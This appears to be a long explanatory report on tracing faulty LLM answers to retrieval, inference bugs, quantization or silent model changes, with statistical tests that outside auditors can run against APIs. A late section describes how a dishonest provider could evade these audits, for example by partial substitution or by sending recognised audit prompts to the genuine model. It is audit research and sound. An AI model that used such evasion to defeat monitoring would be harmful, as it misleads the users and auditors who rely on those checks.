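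Attribution scores don't reliably distinguish passages a model learned in training from passages it first sees in its context. Trinh and colleagues fine-tuned models on some passages and then mixed those passages with new ones in the context. They adapted four attribution methods to label each passage as learned or new. The best method was right 52% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Changing the text works better than deleting it. The investigator can replace 90 with 70 throughout the pasted page and ask again. If the assistant answers "70 days", it is using the page. If it still answers "90 days", the figure probably comes from the weights.

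### Citations as evidence

Many products display links beside their statements, but a link doesn't prove that the model used that page. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) replaced values, mostly dates, in retrieved passages to measure how often models ignore their sources. Across six open models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, 1.2% to 15.7% of the classifiable claims repeated the original value from memory. In the four models above 1.5 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of these claims had a citation, even though the edited passages no longer contained the value.

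The rates depend on the size of the edit. For the largest model, the share of answers from memory was 8.5% when the new date was 2 to 5 years away and 17.6% when it was 120 to 200 years away. A model may be more likely to ignore a page that is obviously wrong, so these figures might overstate how often it ignores an ordinary page.

Abbas and colleagues also tried software that checks whether a passage supports a claim. It did no better than chance at identifying which claims came from the model's memory and which came from the passages. They attribute this to the model citing passages that agree with its answer when it answers from memory. That may happen in ordinary use, but in this experiment the edit had removed the original value from every passage, so the software should have detected a contradiction. The software's insensitivity to a changed date seems a better explanation here.

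Khan and Bhuyan tested citations with a different method, adapted from *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024). They copied four words from a model's own answer into a passage it had not cited, then asked the question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the edit, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, although the article about Ledger was still in the context.

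With an ordinary 7-billion-parameter model, the citation moved to the edited passage for 9.1% to 14.8% of claims on three datasets based on Wikipedia, and for 2.9% on one based on web text. Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge a more charitable reading, that the model may have cited the edited passage because the copied words made it appear to support the claim. Either way, the citation depended on matching words and not on where the answer came from.

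In some products, the model that writes the answer doesn't choose the sources shown with it. *MegaMem* (2026) describes a system in which a separate component lists supporting documents after the answer is complete. Without that component, the answers were just as good, but the average number of listed documents rose from 2.31 to 5.00. Such a list can help a reader check a claim, but it doesn't directly record what influenced the model.

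Citations don't always support the claims they accompany. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites an evaluation in which the linked page supported the claim 78% of the time for OpenAI's Deep Research and 94% of the time for Claude with search. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) compared research reports by 14 models and found that the models were better at providing working links to relevant pages than at factual accuracy.

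A citation is still a good lead because it gives the investigator a page to paste in. It becomes strong evidence if the page and the answer share a mistake that the model is unlikely to have produced from memory, such as a misprinted fare.

### Private indexes and changed pages

Outsiders usually see only the pages that a product cites, but the wrapper may have inserted others that influenced the answer more. If the index contains private documents, such as an airline's internal manuals, outsiders may be unable to read the source. The ranking rules and similarity scores are also on the company's servers, so they can't tell whether a missing document was never indexed or ranked just below the cutoff. Users in the nine-day incident could notice the wrong answers but couldn't see the fall in similarity that explained them.

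Public pages can change after the product reads them, and the product may have used a copy that its index stored weeks earlier. Someone who follows the link later may find the correct 30-day rule and wrongly conclude that the model misread it. Saving the cited page at the time of the answer reduces this risk, and a web archive sometimes has a copy from the right week. But only the text that the wrapper inserted shows for certain what the model was given, and a company that logged just the page's address no longer has that text.

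## Inference code and serving infrastructure

Inference code can give different results on two servers with the same weights, or on one server from one minute to the next, so a company may be unable to reproduce an answer even if it saved every word it sent to the model.

### Temperature, top-k and top-p

Suppose the airline's assistant has the correct 30-day rule in its context and has just written "You can claim a refund within". For the next token, the model assigns a probability of 0.60 to "30", 0.25 to "thirty", 0.10 to "one" (the start of "one month") and 0.05 to "90". Inference code can apply three settings before it draws a token.

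At temperature $T$, the new probability of token $i$ is

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Temperatures below 1 sharpen the probability distribution, and temperatures above 1 flatten it. At zero the formula is undefined, so the code takes the most likely token, which is called greedy decoding. Top-k selection keeps only the $k$ most likely tokens. Top-p selection adds tokens in order from the most likely until their total probability reaches $p$, and discards the rest. After either cut, the code scales up the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1.

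| | "30" | "thirty" | "one" | "90" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 0.60 | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.43 | 0.28 | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Top-k, $k = 2$ | 0.71 | 0.29 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p, $p = 0.9$ | 0.63 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0 |
| Bug drops the likeliest token | 0 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.125 |

In the last row, the three remaining tokens add up to 0.40, and dividing each by 0.40 gives the new values. The assistant now says 90 days one time in eight instead of one in twenty, and otherwise still gives roughly the right period in different words. The damage is worse where only one token makes sense. If "30" had a probability of 0.99, losing it would leave only tokens with a combined probability of 0.01.

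Badly chosen decoding settings can make a model's answers worse even when the code works. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes how users of the company's open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking reported odd benchmark scores. Moonshot traced a significant portion of these cases to misused decoding settings. Its own API now enforces a temperature of 1.0 and a top-p of 0.95 when the model reasons.

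### Three bugs in Claude, August and September 2025

In early August 2025, some users of Anthropic's Claude models began complaining about worse answers. Anthropic couldn't distinguish these complaints from the usual ones until late August, when they became so frequent that the company opened an investigation. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) attributes the worse answers to three overlapping infrastructure bugs.

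The earliest problem was in routing. From August 5, the system sent about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for contexts of up to a million tokens, a feature Anthropic was still preparing. On August 29, a routine change to load balancing sent many more short requests to those servers. In the worst hour, on August 31, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Anthropic does not explain why the long-context servers gave worse answers to short requests.

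About 30% of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in this period had at least one message misrouted. The share could be this large because each user sends many requests. Even at a constant misrouting rate of 0.8%, someone who sent 45 requests, each routed independently, would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted. But the routing was "sticky", so follow-up messages tended to go to the same server as the message before. Some users therefore got a long run of bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, and their reports contradicted each other.

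On August 25, Anthropic misconfigured the servers for its own API that run on TPUs, Google's AI chips. A performance optimization then occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. Answers to English questions could have Thai or Chinese characters in the middle, and code could contain obvious syntax errors. The problem affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 until August 28 and Sonnet 4 until September 2, when Anthropic reversed the change.

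The remaining bug made the code drop the most likely token, as in the last row of the table. Its history goes back to December 2024, when Anthropic noticed that its TPU code occasionally did this at temperature zero. Engineers added a workaround and later found the cause, a mismatch between number formats. Claude's probabilities were in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that keeps only two or three significant digits. The TPU's vector processor works natively in 32 bits, so the compiler, which translates code into chip instructions, could convert some steps to 32 bits for speed.

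Suppose two tokens have probabilities of 0.4012 and 0.4008. In bfloat16, both round to 0.4004 and tie, but in 32 bits the first is higher. Steps run at different precisions could therefore produce different results for which token was most probable, and sometimes the token that was actually most probable was dropped altogether.

On August 26, 2025, Anthropic deployed a rewrite that fixed the mismatch, and removed the workaround because it no longer seemed necessary. But the workaround had been hiding a deeper bug. Anthropic uses top-p selection, typically with a threshold of 0.99 or 0.999, and its code found the most likely tokens with an approximate top-k operation. This shortcut should have risked mistakes only among the least likely candidates, but the compiled operation returned completely wrong results for certain model configurations and batch sizes (the number of requests a server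 processes together).

The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools. Anthropic confirmed it in Haiku 3.5 and inferred from user reports that Opus 3 was probably affected. It could not reproduce the bug in Sonnet 4 but reversed the change there too. It then replaced the approximate operation with an exact one.

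### Why Anthropic was slow to find them

Before a release, Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and safety evaluations, makes spot checks, and tries the change on a small group first. These evaluations missed the degradation, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Small effects are also hard to distinguish from random variation. Suppose 0.8% of requests go wrong and half of those end in a wrong answer. On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, the model would get about four more wrong, but chance typically moves a score of 80% by about 13 questions.

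Privacy rules also slowed the search. Anthropic restricts when its engineers can read conversations, especially ones that users have not submitted as feedback, so engineers often couldn't examine the bad answers they were trying to reproduce. Complaints jumped on August 29, but nobody immediately connected them with that day's load-balancing change, which had seemed routine.

Anthropic's main remedy is more sensitive evaluations, run continuously on the live system. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes commenter Mike Hearn, who was struck by the apparent lack of unit tests, which check one piece of code against known correct results. His criticism is reasonable because an approximate top-k is easy to compare with an exact one. But a test that runs the function alone could miss a bug that depends on the surrounding operations,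 so Anthropic probably needs both unit tests and live evaluations.

Outsiders had to rely on Anthropic for nearly all of this information, and its account changed as it learned more. On September 9, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a public incident notice, listed two bugs as resolved. It did not mention the corrupted characters, and Anthropic added Opus 3 to the affected models only on September 12. According to the postmortem, the routing fix finished reaching Anthropic's own platform by September 16. So a user who still got bad answers on September 10 could easily have blamed the model weights.

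Anthropic says it never lowers quality because of demand or server load. The postmortem is consistent with that claim, but outsiders can't check the claim from the model's answers. The postmortem's technical explanation is easier to believe because Anthropic showed code that reproduces the precision mismatch and shared a reproduction of the top-k bug with the compiler's engineers.

### Server load and rounding

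Answers can also vary when the code has no bugs. Computers round after each addition, so the order in which numbers are added can change the total. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of adding 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 in bfloat16, a format in which the next number above 1 is about 1.0078. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, and adding 1 then gives 1.0043, which rounds up to 1.0078. If 1 is added earlier, each small number is lost to rounding and the total is exactly 1.

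A model performs a huge number of such sums for every token. The differences are tiny, but they can change which token ranks first when two are nearly tied. In one case from Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% on one setup, while on another "have" was ahead by 46.65% to 46.64%. Greedy decoding therefore chose different words, and every later token depended on that choice.

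In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reported that a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model produced 80 different completions when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 completions were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd token they diverged, and 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" while eight gave it as "New York City".

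Yuan and colleagues attribute the changing order of addition to the timing of parallel threads on the chip. Thinking Machines Lab attributes it to server load instead, because a GPU that repeats the same multiplication on the same numbers gives exactly the same result every time. With a large batch, each core of the chip can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. With a small batch, this would leave many cores idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and combines the partial results, which changes the order. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

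The lab tested this explanation by rewriting the operations so that the order stayed the same at every batch size. All 1,000 completions then matched, which is strong evidence for the explanation, at least for this software. In a separate speed test, a job that normally took 26 seconds took 42 seconds with the faster of two versions of the fix.

Such variation can change whether an answer is right. Yuan and colleagues ran four models under 12 combinations of GPU type, GPU count and batch size, always with greedy decoding. In bfloat16, one small reasoning model's accuracy on a mathematics competition had a standard deviation of 9.15 percentage points across the 12 setups, compared with 1.71 for an ordinary chat model of similar size. Reasoning models write much longer answers, with more near-ties between candidate tokens. In 32-bit arithmetic, both standard deviations were practically zero.

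Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, changed only the number format, comparing bfloat16 with another 16-bit format on the same hardware. Depending on the model and test, 49% to 100% of prompts produced different text. For one 3-billion-parameter model, 19% of grade-school math problems went from right to wrong or the reverse. Correctness changed less often on programming tasks. The same model produced identical text only 26.2% of the time, but the programs' test results matched 97.6% of the time, so most changes in wording were harmless.

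This variation complicates controlled replay. If an investigator removes a line from the system prompt, reruns the request once at temperature zero and gets a different answer, removing the line may not have caused the difference. She first has to repeat the original request many times to find out how much the answer varies when the prompt stays the same.

### Reduced-precision weights

A company that hosts a model can save memory by storing the weights in fewer bits, which is called quantization. A model with 100 billion weights takes up about 200 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 50 gigabytes at 4 bits. In a simple 4-bit scheme, each weight is rounded to the nearest of 16 levels, so if the levels are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.137 becomes 0.1. This produces a new set of weights, but the host made it and the developer's originals are unchanged, so any misbehavior caused by the rounding originates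 in the serving layer.

Quantization affects every request to a host that uses it, unlike rounding that varies with server load. Customers often can't tell whether a host uses it. *Forty Questions* (2026) examined 104 endpoints, or separately hosted versions, of 14 open models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many hosts. The endpoints' declared precision ranged from 16 bits to 4, and some hosts declared none. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where people compare models, warns that some hosts may serve versions at 8 bits or lower without saying so. Differences between two models on such a site may therefore be partly due to their hosts.

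*Token Arena* (Gao, Wang and Yu, 2026) compared 19 endpoints for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The six that their hosts labeled 8-bit or "Turbo" scored 5.5 points lower on one mathematics test and 9.0 points lower on another than the 13 it classed as full precision. The size of the loss is uncertain because the paper's abstract gives a largest gap of 12.5 points between endpoints, while its results give 9.5 for what appears to be the same test. The hosts may also have differed in software and settings, so lower precision may not explain the whole loss.

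### Templates and tool calls at different hosts

The same open model weights can produce very different behavior at two hosts, because each host has to format the context and interpret the output. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) found that hosts also differ in the context lengths and protocols they support.

In *K2-Vendor-Verifier Now Includes "Kimi K2 Thinking"* (2025), Moonshot AI reported that its Kimi K2 models performed inconsistently across hosts and that customers had no easy way to check for this. The company released a test to help. According to EvalScope's *K2-Vendor-Verifier*, the test replays a fixed set of conversations at another host and compares the results with those from Moonshot's own API, looking at the reason each response ended and the tool calls it contained.

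vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy* describes what happened when an engineer ran this test on vLLM, open-source software for serving models. The test has 4,000 requests.

| | Valid tool calls | Invalid tool calls |
|---|---|---|
| Moonshot's API | 1,286 | 0 |
| vLLM, at first | 218 | 30 |
| vLLM, after fixes | 1,007 | 318 |

(The text of the same post gives 971 valid calls after the fixes.)

Most of the missing tool calls came from the chat template. When the engineer applied the template by hand, outside vLLM, and sent the finished text to a lower-level vLLM interface, most of the failures disappeared, so the weights could not have been the main cause. As a security measure, vLLM passed a template only the options that the template's code explicitly named. Kimi's code accepted the option that opens the assistant's reply but did not name it, so vLLM silently left it out. The model then received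 text that stopped after the user's message, and it continued in plain prose instead of calling a tool.

A smaller group of failures came from earlier messages with no text. vLLM converted the empty text into a list, which Kimi's template could not handle, so brackets and code ended up in the middle of the prompt.

Other calls were lost after the model had written them. Kimi's tool calls are supposed to have labels such as "functions.search:2", but the model sometimes wrote "search:2", particularly when the conversation already contained labels in that style from another system. vLLM's parser, the code that reads tool calls, discarded the whole call when the label had no dot. Moonshot's API avoids this by renaming old labels before the model receives them.

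After the fixes, many of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the current request did not offer, such as an image generator from earlier in the conversation. The post attributes these errors to the model. Moonshot's API has a component called the Enforcer that restricts token choice so that the model can only call available tools. The API's perfect score is therefore partly a result of its inference code, which can hide faults in the weights as well as cause errors of its own.

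Moonshot sells access to its own API, so it has an interest in showing that other hosts are worse. The vLLM case supports its claim that the differences between hosts are real, but Moonshot was partly at fault, since it had to correct its own published template to fix both formatting faults. The company has since added checks of image input and long mathematical answers, which can expose memory bugs and quantization damage that short tests miss. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight GPUs each.

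### Intermittent faults and the wrong script

Characters from the wrong script are the clearest sign of a fault in inference code, and they have appeared in more than one company's products. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) describes an investigation by OpenAI's Codex team after users complained that the programming tool was getting worse. In one example, an answer switched from English to Korean partway through. The team traced such switches to a bug in constrained sampling, which restricts token choices so that the output fits a required format. The bug produced token sequences unlike those the model had learned from, which led it to switch languages.

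A multilingual model might occasionally switch languages without an inference bug, so one stray character proves little. The evidence is stronger if the characters first appear on a particular date and only at one host. Their absence is weak evidence that the inference code is sound, because OpenAI's bug affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions, and Anthropic's routing error and most of the template faults at vLLM produced what looked like ordinary bad answers, with no strange characters.

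Checking whether a problem depends on the host or hardware is more widely useful. In August 2025, someone who suspected Sonnet 4's weights could have sent the same questions through Amazon Bedrock, where misrouting peaked at 0.18% of requests and the corrupted characters never appeared. Better answers there would have been evidence that the weights were not the cause. Open models are easier to compare across hosts, but the results are harder to interpret. *DiFR* (2025) sent 2,000 prompts to five public hosts of Llama 3.1 8B at temperature zero and found substantial differences in how closely they matched a reference version. Heavy quantization could explain a poor match, but so could a harmless difference in template or tokenizer.

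If an intermittent fault affects 0.8% of requests, an investigator needs about 373 independent attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Sticky routing makes detection harder, because repeated attempts in one conversation may all reach the same healthy server. Each attempt should therefore start a new conversation. Statistical tests can then help separate a real change from chance.

Users normally can't see which server or chip produced an answer. OpenAI's engineers could trace a reported conversation to the exact hardware only after they improved a feedback command. They then tested each type of hardware separately and found slightly worse performance on some older machines, which OpenAI retired. They also found two extra newline characters around the description of the model's tools and concluded that these were harmless. They found no single large fault behind the complaints.

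Company incident records probably undercount faults that produce fluent but wrong answers, because a fault that sets off no alarm is recorded only if somebody complains. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) classified 156 serious incidents at Microsoft from April to June 2025. About 74% appeared as a general server error, and only about five of the 156 involved invalid output from a misconfiguration. The low count may instead mean that such faults are rare.

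## Statistical tests for a change behind an API

An investigator outside the company can't see which server produced an answer or whether its software changed, but she can look for a change by comparing answers collected last month with answers collected today. She can also compare a host's answers with those from a copy of the model that she runs herself. Inference code draws tokens at random, so two sets of answers will differ somewhat even if the same unchanged system produced both. A statistical test estimates whether the difference is larger than chance would explain.

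### False alarms and missed changes

Let $P(y \mid x)$ be the probability that the first system gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, and $Q(y \mid x)$ the same probability for the second. The test chooses between two hypotheses:

$$H_0: P(y \mid x) = Q(y \mid x) \text{ for every } x \qquad H_1: P(y \mid x) \neq Q(y \mid x) \text{ for some } x$$

A false alarm means rejecting $H_0$ when nothing has changed. The investigator sets the false-alarm rate in advance, usually at 5% or 1%. The opposite error is missing a real change. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real change, which depends on the size of the change and the number of answers collected. A test with a 5% false-alarm rate and a power near 5% is useless, because raising an alarm at random 5% of the time would work about as well.

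A false-alarm rate that is acceptable for one test is far too high for continuous monitoring. An hourly test at 5% would produce about 438 false alarms a year on an API that never changed.

### Comparing whole answers

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, put the problem in this form and proposed a test that needs only text. It starts from a simple measure of similarity, $k(y, y')$, which is the share of positions at which two answers have the same token. The distance between the two systems is then

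$$\text{MMD} = \mathbb{E}_{P,P}[k] + \mathbb{E}_{Q,Q}[k] - 2\,\mathbb{E}_{P,Q}[k]$$

Each of the three terms is the average similarity of two answers to the same prompt. In the first term, both answers come from the first system; in the second, both come from the second system; and in the third, each system supplies one. If these averages are 0.30, 0.34 and 0.25, the distance is 0.30 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.25, or 0.14. For two identical systems, it would be about zero.

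To judge whether 0.14 is large, the investigator randomly shuffles the answers between the two sets and recalculates the distance, repeating this 1,000 times. If 8 of the shuffles give a distance of 0.14 or more, the p-value is 0.008, and she rejects $H_0$ at the 1% level.

In simulations, Gao and colleagues asked models to continue 25 Wikipedia snippets, collecting an average of ten answers per snippet, each up to 50 tokens long. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, their test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as reduced precision and watermarking (hidden statistical marks in the text). The test was much weaker at distinguishing 16-bit weights from 32-bit ones. It also detected fine-tuning on computer code more than half the time after a single pass through the data, although the prompts were unrelated to code.

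They then audited 31 endpoints for four Llama models at nine companies in the summer of 2024. Each audit cost less than $1. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the 32-bit and the 16-bit versions of Meta's published weights, and eleven failed. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was.

A pass is weaker evidence than a failure. Together AI had disclosed that it used quantization, yet all its endpoints passed, so either the tested endpoints were not quantized or the test missed it. (Liang co-founded Together AI. The paper discloses this and states that no audited company saw the results before publication.)

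### Ranking one answer against a local copy

The provider could detect an audit that asks the same question ten times. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that is harder to detect because it sends each prompt to the API only once and uses ordinary questions from real users. The investigator needs a trusted copy of the model on her own hardware, so the method works only for models with downloadable weights.

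For each of 100 prompts, she collects one answer from the API and 100 from her copy. She gives every answer a score, the log-rank. To calculate it, she finds each token's place in her copy's ordering of possible next tokens and averages the logarithms of those places. An answer made only of first choices scores zero, and unusual choices raise the score. The API's answer then gets a rank among the $m = 100$ local ones:

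$$r_i = \frac{1}{m}\big(\#\{j : s_{ij} < s_i\} + U_i \cdot \#\{j : s_{ij} = s_i\}\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is the score of the API's answer to prompt $i$, the $s_{ij}$ are the local scores, and $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties. If the API's answer scores higher than 73 local answers and ties with none, its rank is 0.73.

If both systems are the same, every rank from 0 to 1 is equally likely. If the API's model makes unusual choices more often, the ranks bunch near 1. The Cramér–von Mises statistic measures how far the $n$ ranks, sorted from lowest to highest, are from an even spread:

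$$\omega^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{n}\left(r_{(k)} - \frac{k - 0.5}{n}\right)^2 + \frac{1}{12n}$$

Here $r_{(k)}$ is the $k$-th lowest rank. With four prompts, ranks spread evenly between 0 and 1 (0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875) give a statistic of 0.02, while ranks of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9 give 0.38.

Zhu and colleagues simulated a provider that secretly uses another model for a share of requests, ranging from none to all, and averaged the statistical power over those shares. Both tests in the table used 100 API answers.

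| Hidden change | Rank test | Whole-answer test |
|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights | 0.39 to 0.64 | 0.21 to 0.63 |
| 8-bit weights | 0.05 to 0.13 | 0.04 to 0.16 |
| System prompt that removes safety limits | 0.86 to 0.90 | 0.75 to 0.82 |

Neither test reliably detected 8-bit weights. Gao and colleagues had found them detectable, but they used 250 longer answers at a higher temperature, which may explain the disagreement.

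On a live Hugging Face endpoint for a Mistral model, the whole-answer test detected a difference every time, while the rank test's power was only 0.19. The endpoint omitted the space at the start of each answer, which shifted every character by one position. After Zhu and colleagues restored the space, the whole-answer test's power fell to 0.21. The test had detected a real difference in the text, but that difference was not evidence of different weights.

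### Word counts and sentiment

An investigator with no reference copy can compare simple features of the text, as Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) do in *You've Changed*. They asked models for thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and measured features such as the number of words, the share of long words and the emotional tone. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic compares one feature across two sets:

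$$D = \max_x |F_1(x) - F_2(x)|$$

$F_1(x)$ is the share of texts in the first set with a value of at most $x$, and $F_2(x)$ is the same for the second. If 60% of last month's reviews had 100 words or fewer but only 45% of today's do, $D$ is at least 0.15.

Testing more features raises the chance of a false alarm. With 11 independent features, each tested at the 5% significance level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{11}$, or 43%. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so a feature counts as changed only if its p-value is below 0.45%.

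Word count, one of the simplest features, was the most sensitive. Dima and colleagues mixed text from two old OpenAI models in different proportions. With 11,000 texts per set, a test on word count detected a difference of three percentage points between mixtures in 97% of cases. With 22,000 texts, it detected a two-point difference in 84% of cases but never a one-point difference. The two models' answers differed greatly in length, so a new version of the same model might be harder to detect than a switch between these two.

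### Prompts on the border between two answers

At temperature zero, most prompts produce the same first token every time. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) look for exceptions, which they call border inputs. For these prompts, two or more tokens are practically tied as the most likely, and a tiny change in the model can break the tie.

The reason is in the temperature formula. If two tokens lead and their raw scores differ by $g$, the probability of the higher one at temperature $T$ is

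$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-g/T}}$$

At a temperature of 0.01, two tokens with exactly tied scores each have a probability of 0.5. If a small change in the weights raises one token's score by 0.05, that token's probability rises to 0.993. On a prompt where one token already leads by 2, the same change has no visible effect, because that token's probability stays almost exactly 1. Chauvin and colleagues prove more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, almost any small change becomes easy to detect on a border input and nearly impossible to detect on any other prompt.

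Exact ties should almost never happen, but rounding and server load produce many near-ties that behave like them. To find one, the investigator sends short random prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. She samples five of these prompts 50 times each as a reference. For each later check, she samples each prompt three more times and compares the shares of each token:

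$$\text{TV} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - q_i|$$

A 50/50 split between two tokens that collapses to one token gives 0.5. Three matching samples from one prompt are weak evidence of a change, since an unchanged 50/50 split produces them a quarter of the time. The chance of this happening on all five prompts is only about 0.1%.

Chauvin and colleagues measured accuracy by the area under the ROC curve, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The test using border inputs scored 0.90 at a cost of $2.20 for a year of hourly checks at GPT-4.1's prices. The whole-answer test scored 0.61 at the same cost and 0.88 at $67.

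A search of up to 2,000 prompts found at least one border input on about three quarters of 131 commercial endpoints. In an earlier trial, Chauvin and colleagues monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One coincided with Together AI's announcement in its public changelog that requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model now went to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

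### Log-probabilities where the API reports them

Counting tokens is an indirect way to estimate probabilities that some APIs report outright. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, send the single letter "x", request one token, and record the log-probabilities of the leading candidates. These values fluctuate from request to request, so an exact comparison would raise constant false alarms. The test instead averages each token's value over ten requests in each set and takes the mean difference over the $n$ tokens observed:

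$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar{a}_i^{(1)} - \bar{a}_i^{(2)}\right|$$

If one token's average moves from −0.10 to −0.16 and another's from −2.4 to −2.1, $S$ is (0.06 + 0.30)/2, or 0.18. Shuffling the requests between the two sets gives the p-value, as in the whole-answer test.

The log-probability method scored 0.915 on the same accuracy scale, compared with 0.878 for a benchmark of 100 algebra questions. The margins of error overlap, so the gain in accuracy is uncertain, but a year of hourly checks would cost only $0.14 with log-probabilities, compared with $332 with the benchmark.

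The scores for border inputs and log-probabilities both come from TinyChange, a test collection that Chauvin's group built. It covers fine-tuning, deleted weights and random noise in models of up to 9 billion parameters. It doesn't include changed system prompts or routing errors, so the scores don't directly measure how well either method detects them.

| Test | What the investigator needs | API answers per check |
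|---|---|---|
| Whole answers | Text and a reference set | 250 |
| Rank | Text and the model's weights | 100 |
| Text features | Text and an earlier set | 11,000 to 22,000 |
| Border inputs | Text at temperature zero and an earlier set | 15, one token each |
| Log-probabilities | Log-probabilities and an earlier set | 10, one token each |

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues could reach through OpenRouter reported log-probabilities. They tracked 189 endpoints hourly for more than four months. To avoid constant false alarms, they counted a change only when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, none of them at OpenAI. Of these changes, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to stay the same. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected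 changes, two declined to give details and two didn't reply.

### Providers that try to hide a substitution

A provider might sell one model and deliberately serve a cheaper one. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) examines how well several methods detect this and how a dishonest provider could defeat them.

| Method | What it can detect | What it missed | Countermeasure |
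|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier trained on each model's style | A different model, often a different size | 8-bit weights (about 50% accuracy, the same as guessing) | Serving a quantized copy |
| Asking the model what it is | Model family and developer | Size and precision | A system prompt that gives it another name |
| Whole-answer test | 8-bit weights in 70-billion-parameter models | 8-bit weights in smaller models | Substituting only some requests |
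| Benchmark scores | A much weaker model | 8-bit weights, in most cases | Recognizing benchmark questions, or hiding the temperature |
| Log-probabilities | Small changes to the weights | Differences hidden by variation between servers | Not reporting them |

Benchmarks failed to detect 8-bit weights because the scores barely changed. Llama 3 70B scored 78.2% on a general-knowledge test at full precision and 77.8% at 8 bits, and the 8-bit version did better on a set of hard science questions. Checking for exact matches would flag every provider as having changed the model. Even with greedy decoding, none of the answers that Cai and colleagues got from commercial APIs exactly matched their own copies' answers to the same 100 prompts.

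Random substitution is an easy and effective way for a provider to avoid detection. When only 20% of the answers came from the 8-bit model, the power of the whole-answer test fell to about 5%, the same as its false-alarm rate. Collecting more answers could increase the power, but the provider could offset this by substituting less often.

A provider that recognizes audit questions can send just those to the genuine model. The rank test is harder to evade this way because its prompts look like ordinary traffic, though Zhu and colleagues did not test it against a provider that knew how it worked. A daily request containing only "x" is much easier to spot. A provider can also block short requests, whatever its motive. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 tokens of output for GPT-4.1 requests sent through OpenRouter, which made one-token checks there impossible.

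Cai and colleagues consider comparing log-probabilities the strongest software method, but still not accurate enough, because an unchanged model's log-probabilities varied between GPUs and software versions. They see more promise in secure hardware that can prove which code and weights it is running. In their test, using this hardware reduced throughput by less than 3% with 64 simultaneous requests. This method works only if the provider adopts it, and the user has to trust the chip's manufacturer instead of the provider.

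### A fault in 0.8% of requests

An accidental fault can be as hard to find as a deliberate substitution if it is rare. Suppose it affects 0.8% of requests, the share that Anthropic's routing error first affected, and that it leaves an unmistakable mark such as Thai characters in an English answer. If each request has the same independent chance of being affected, the probability of at least one sighting in $n$ requests is

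$$1 - (1 - 0.008)^n$$

Setting this to 0.95 gives $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln 0.992$, which rounds up to 373. If only half of the affected requests show the mark, the rate is 0.4% and the investigator needs 748 requests. If she sees nothing in 373 requests, she can be 95% confident that the rate of visible faults is below 0.8%, but not that it is zero.

The calculation assumes that she can recognize the fault from one example. If affected answers are instead fluent but wrong, and the assistant normally gets 20% of questions wrong, the fault raises the error rate only to 20.6%. To detect that rise 95% of the time, with a false-alarm rate of 5%, she would need about 100,000 answers from before the fault and as many from after it. The feature test failed to detect one-point differences with 22,000 texts, which suggests that it would do no better.

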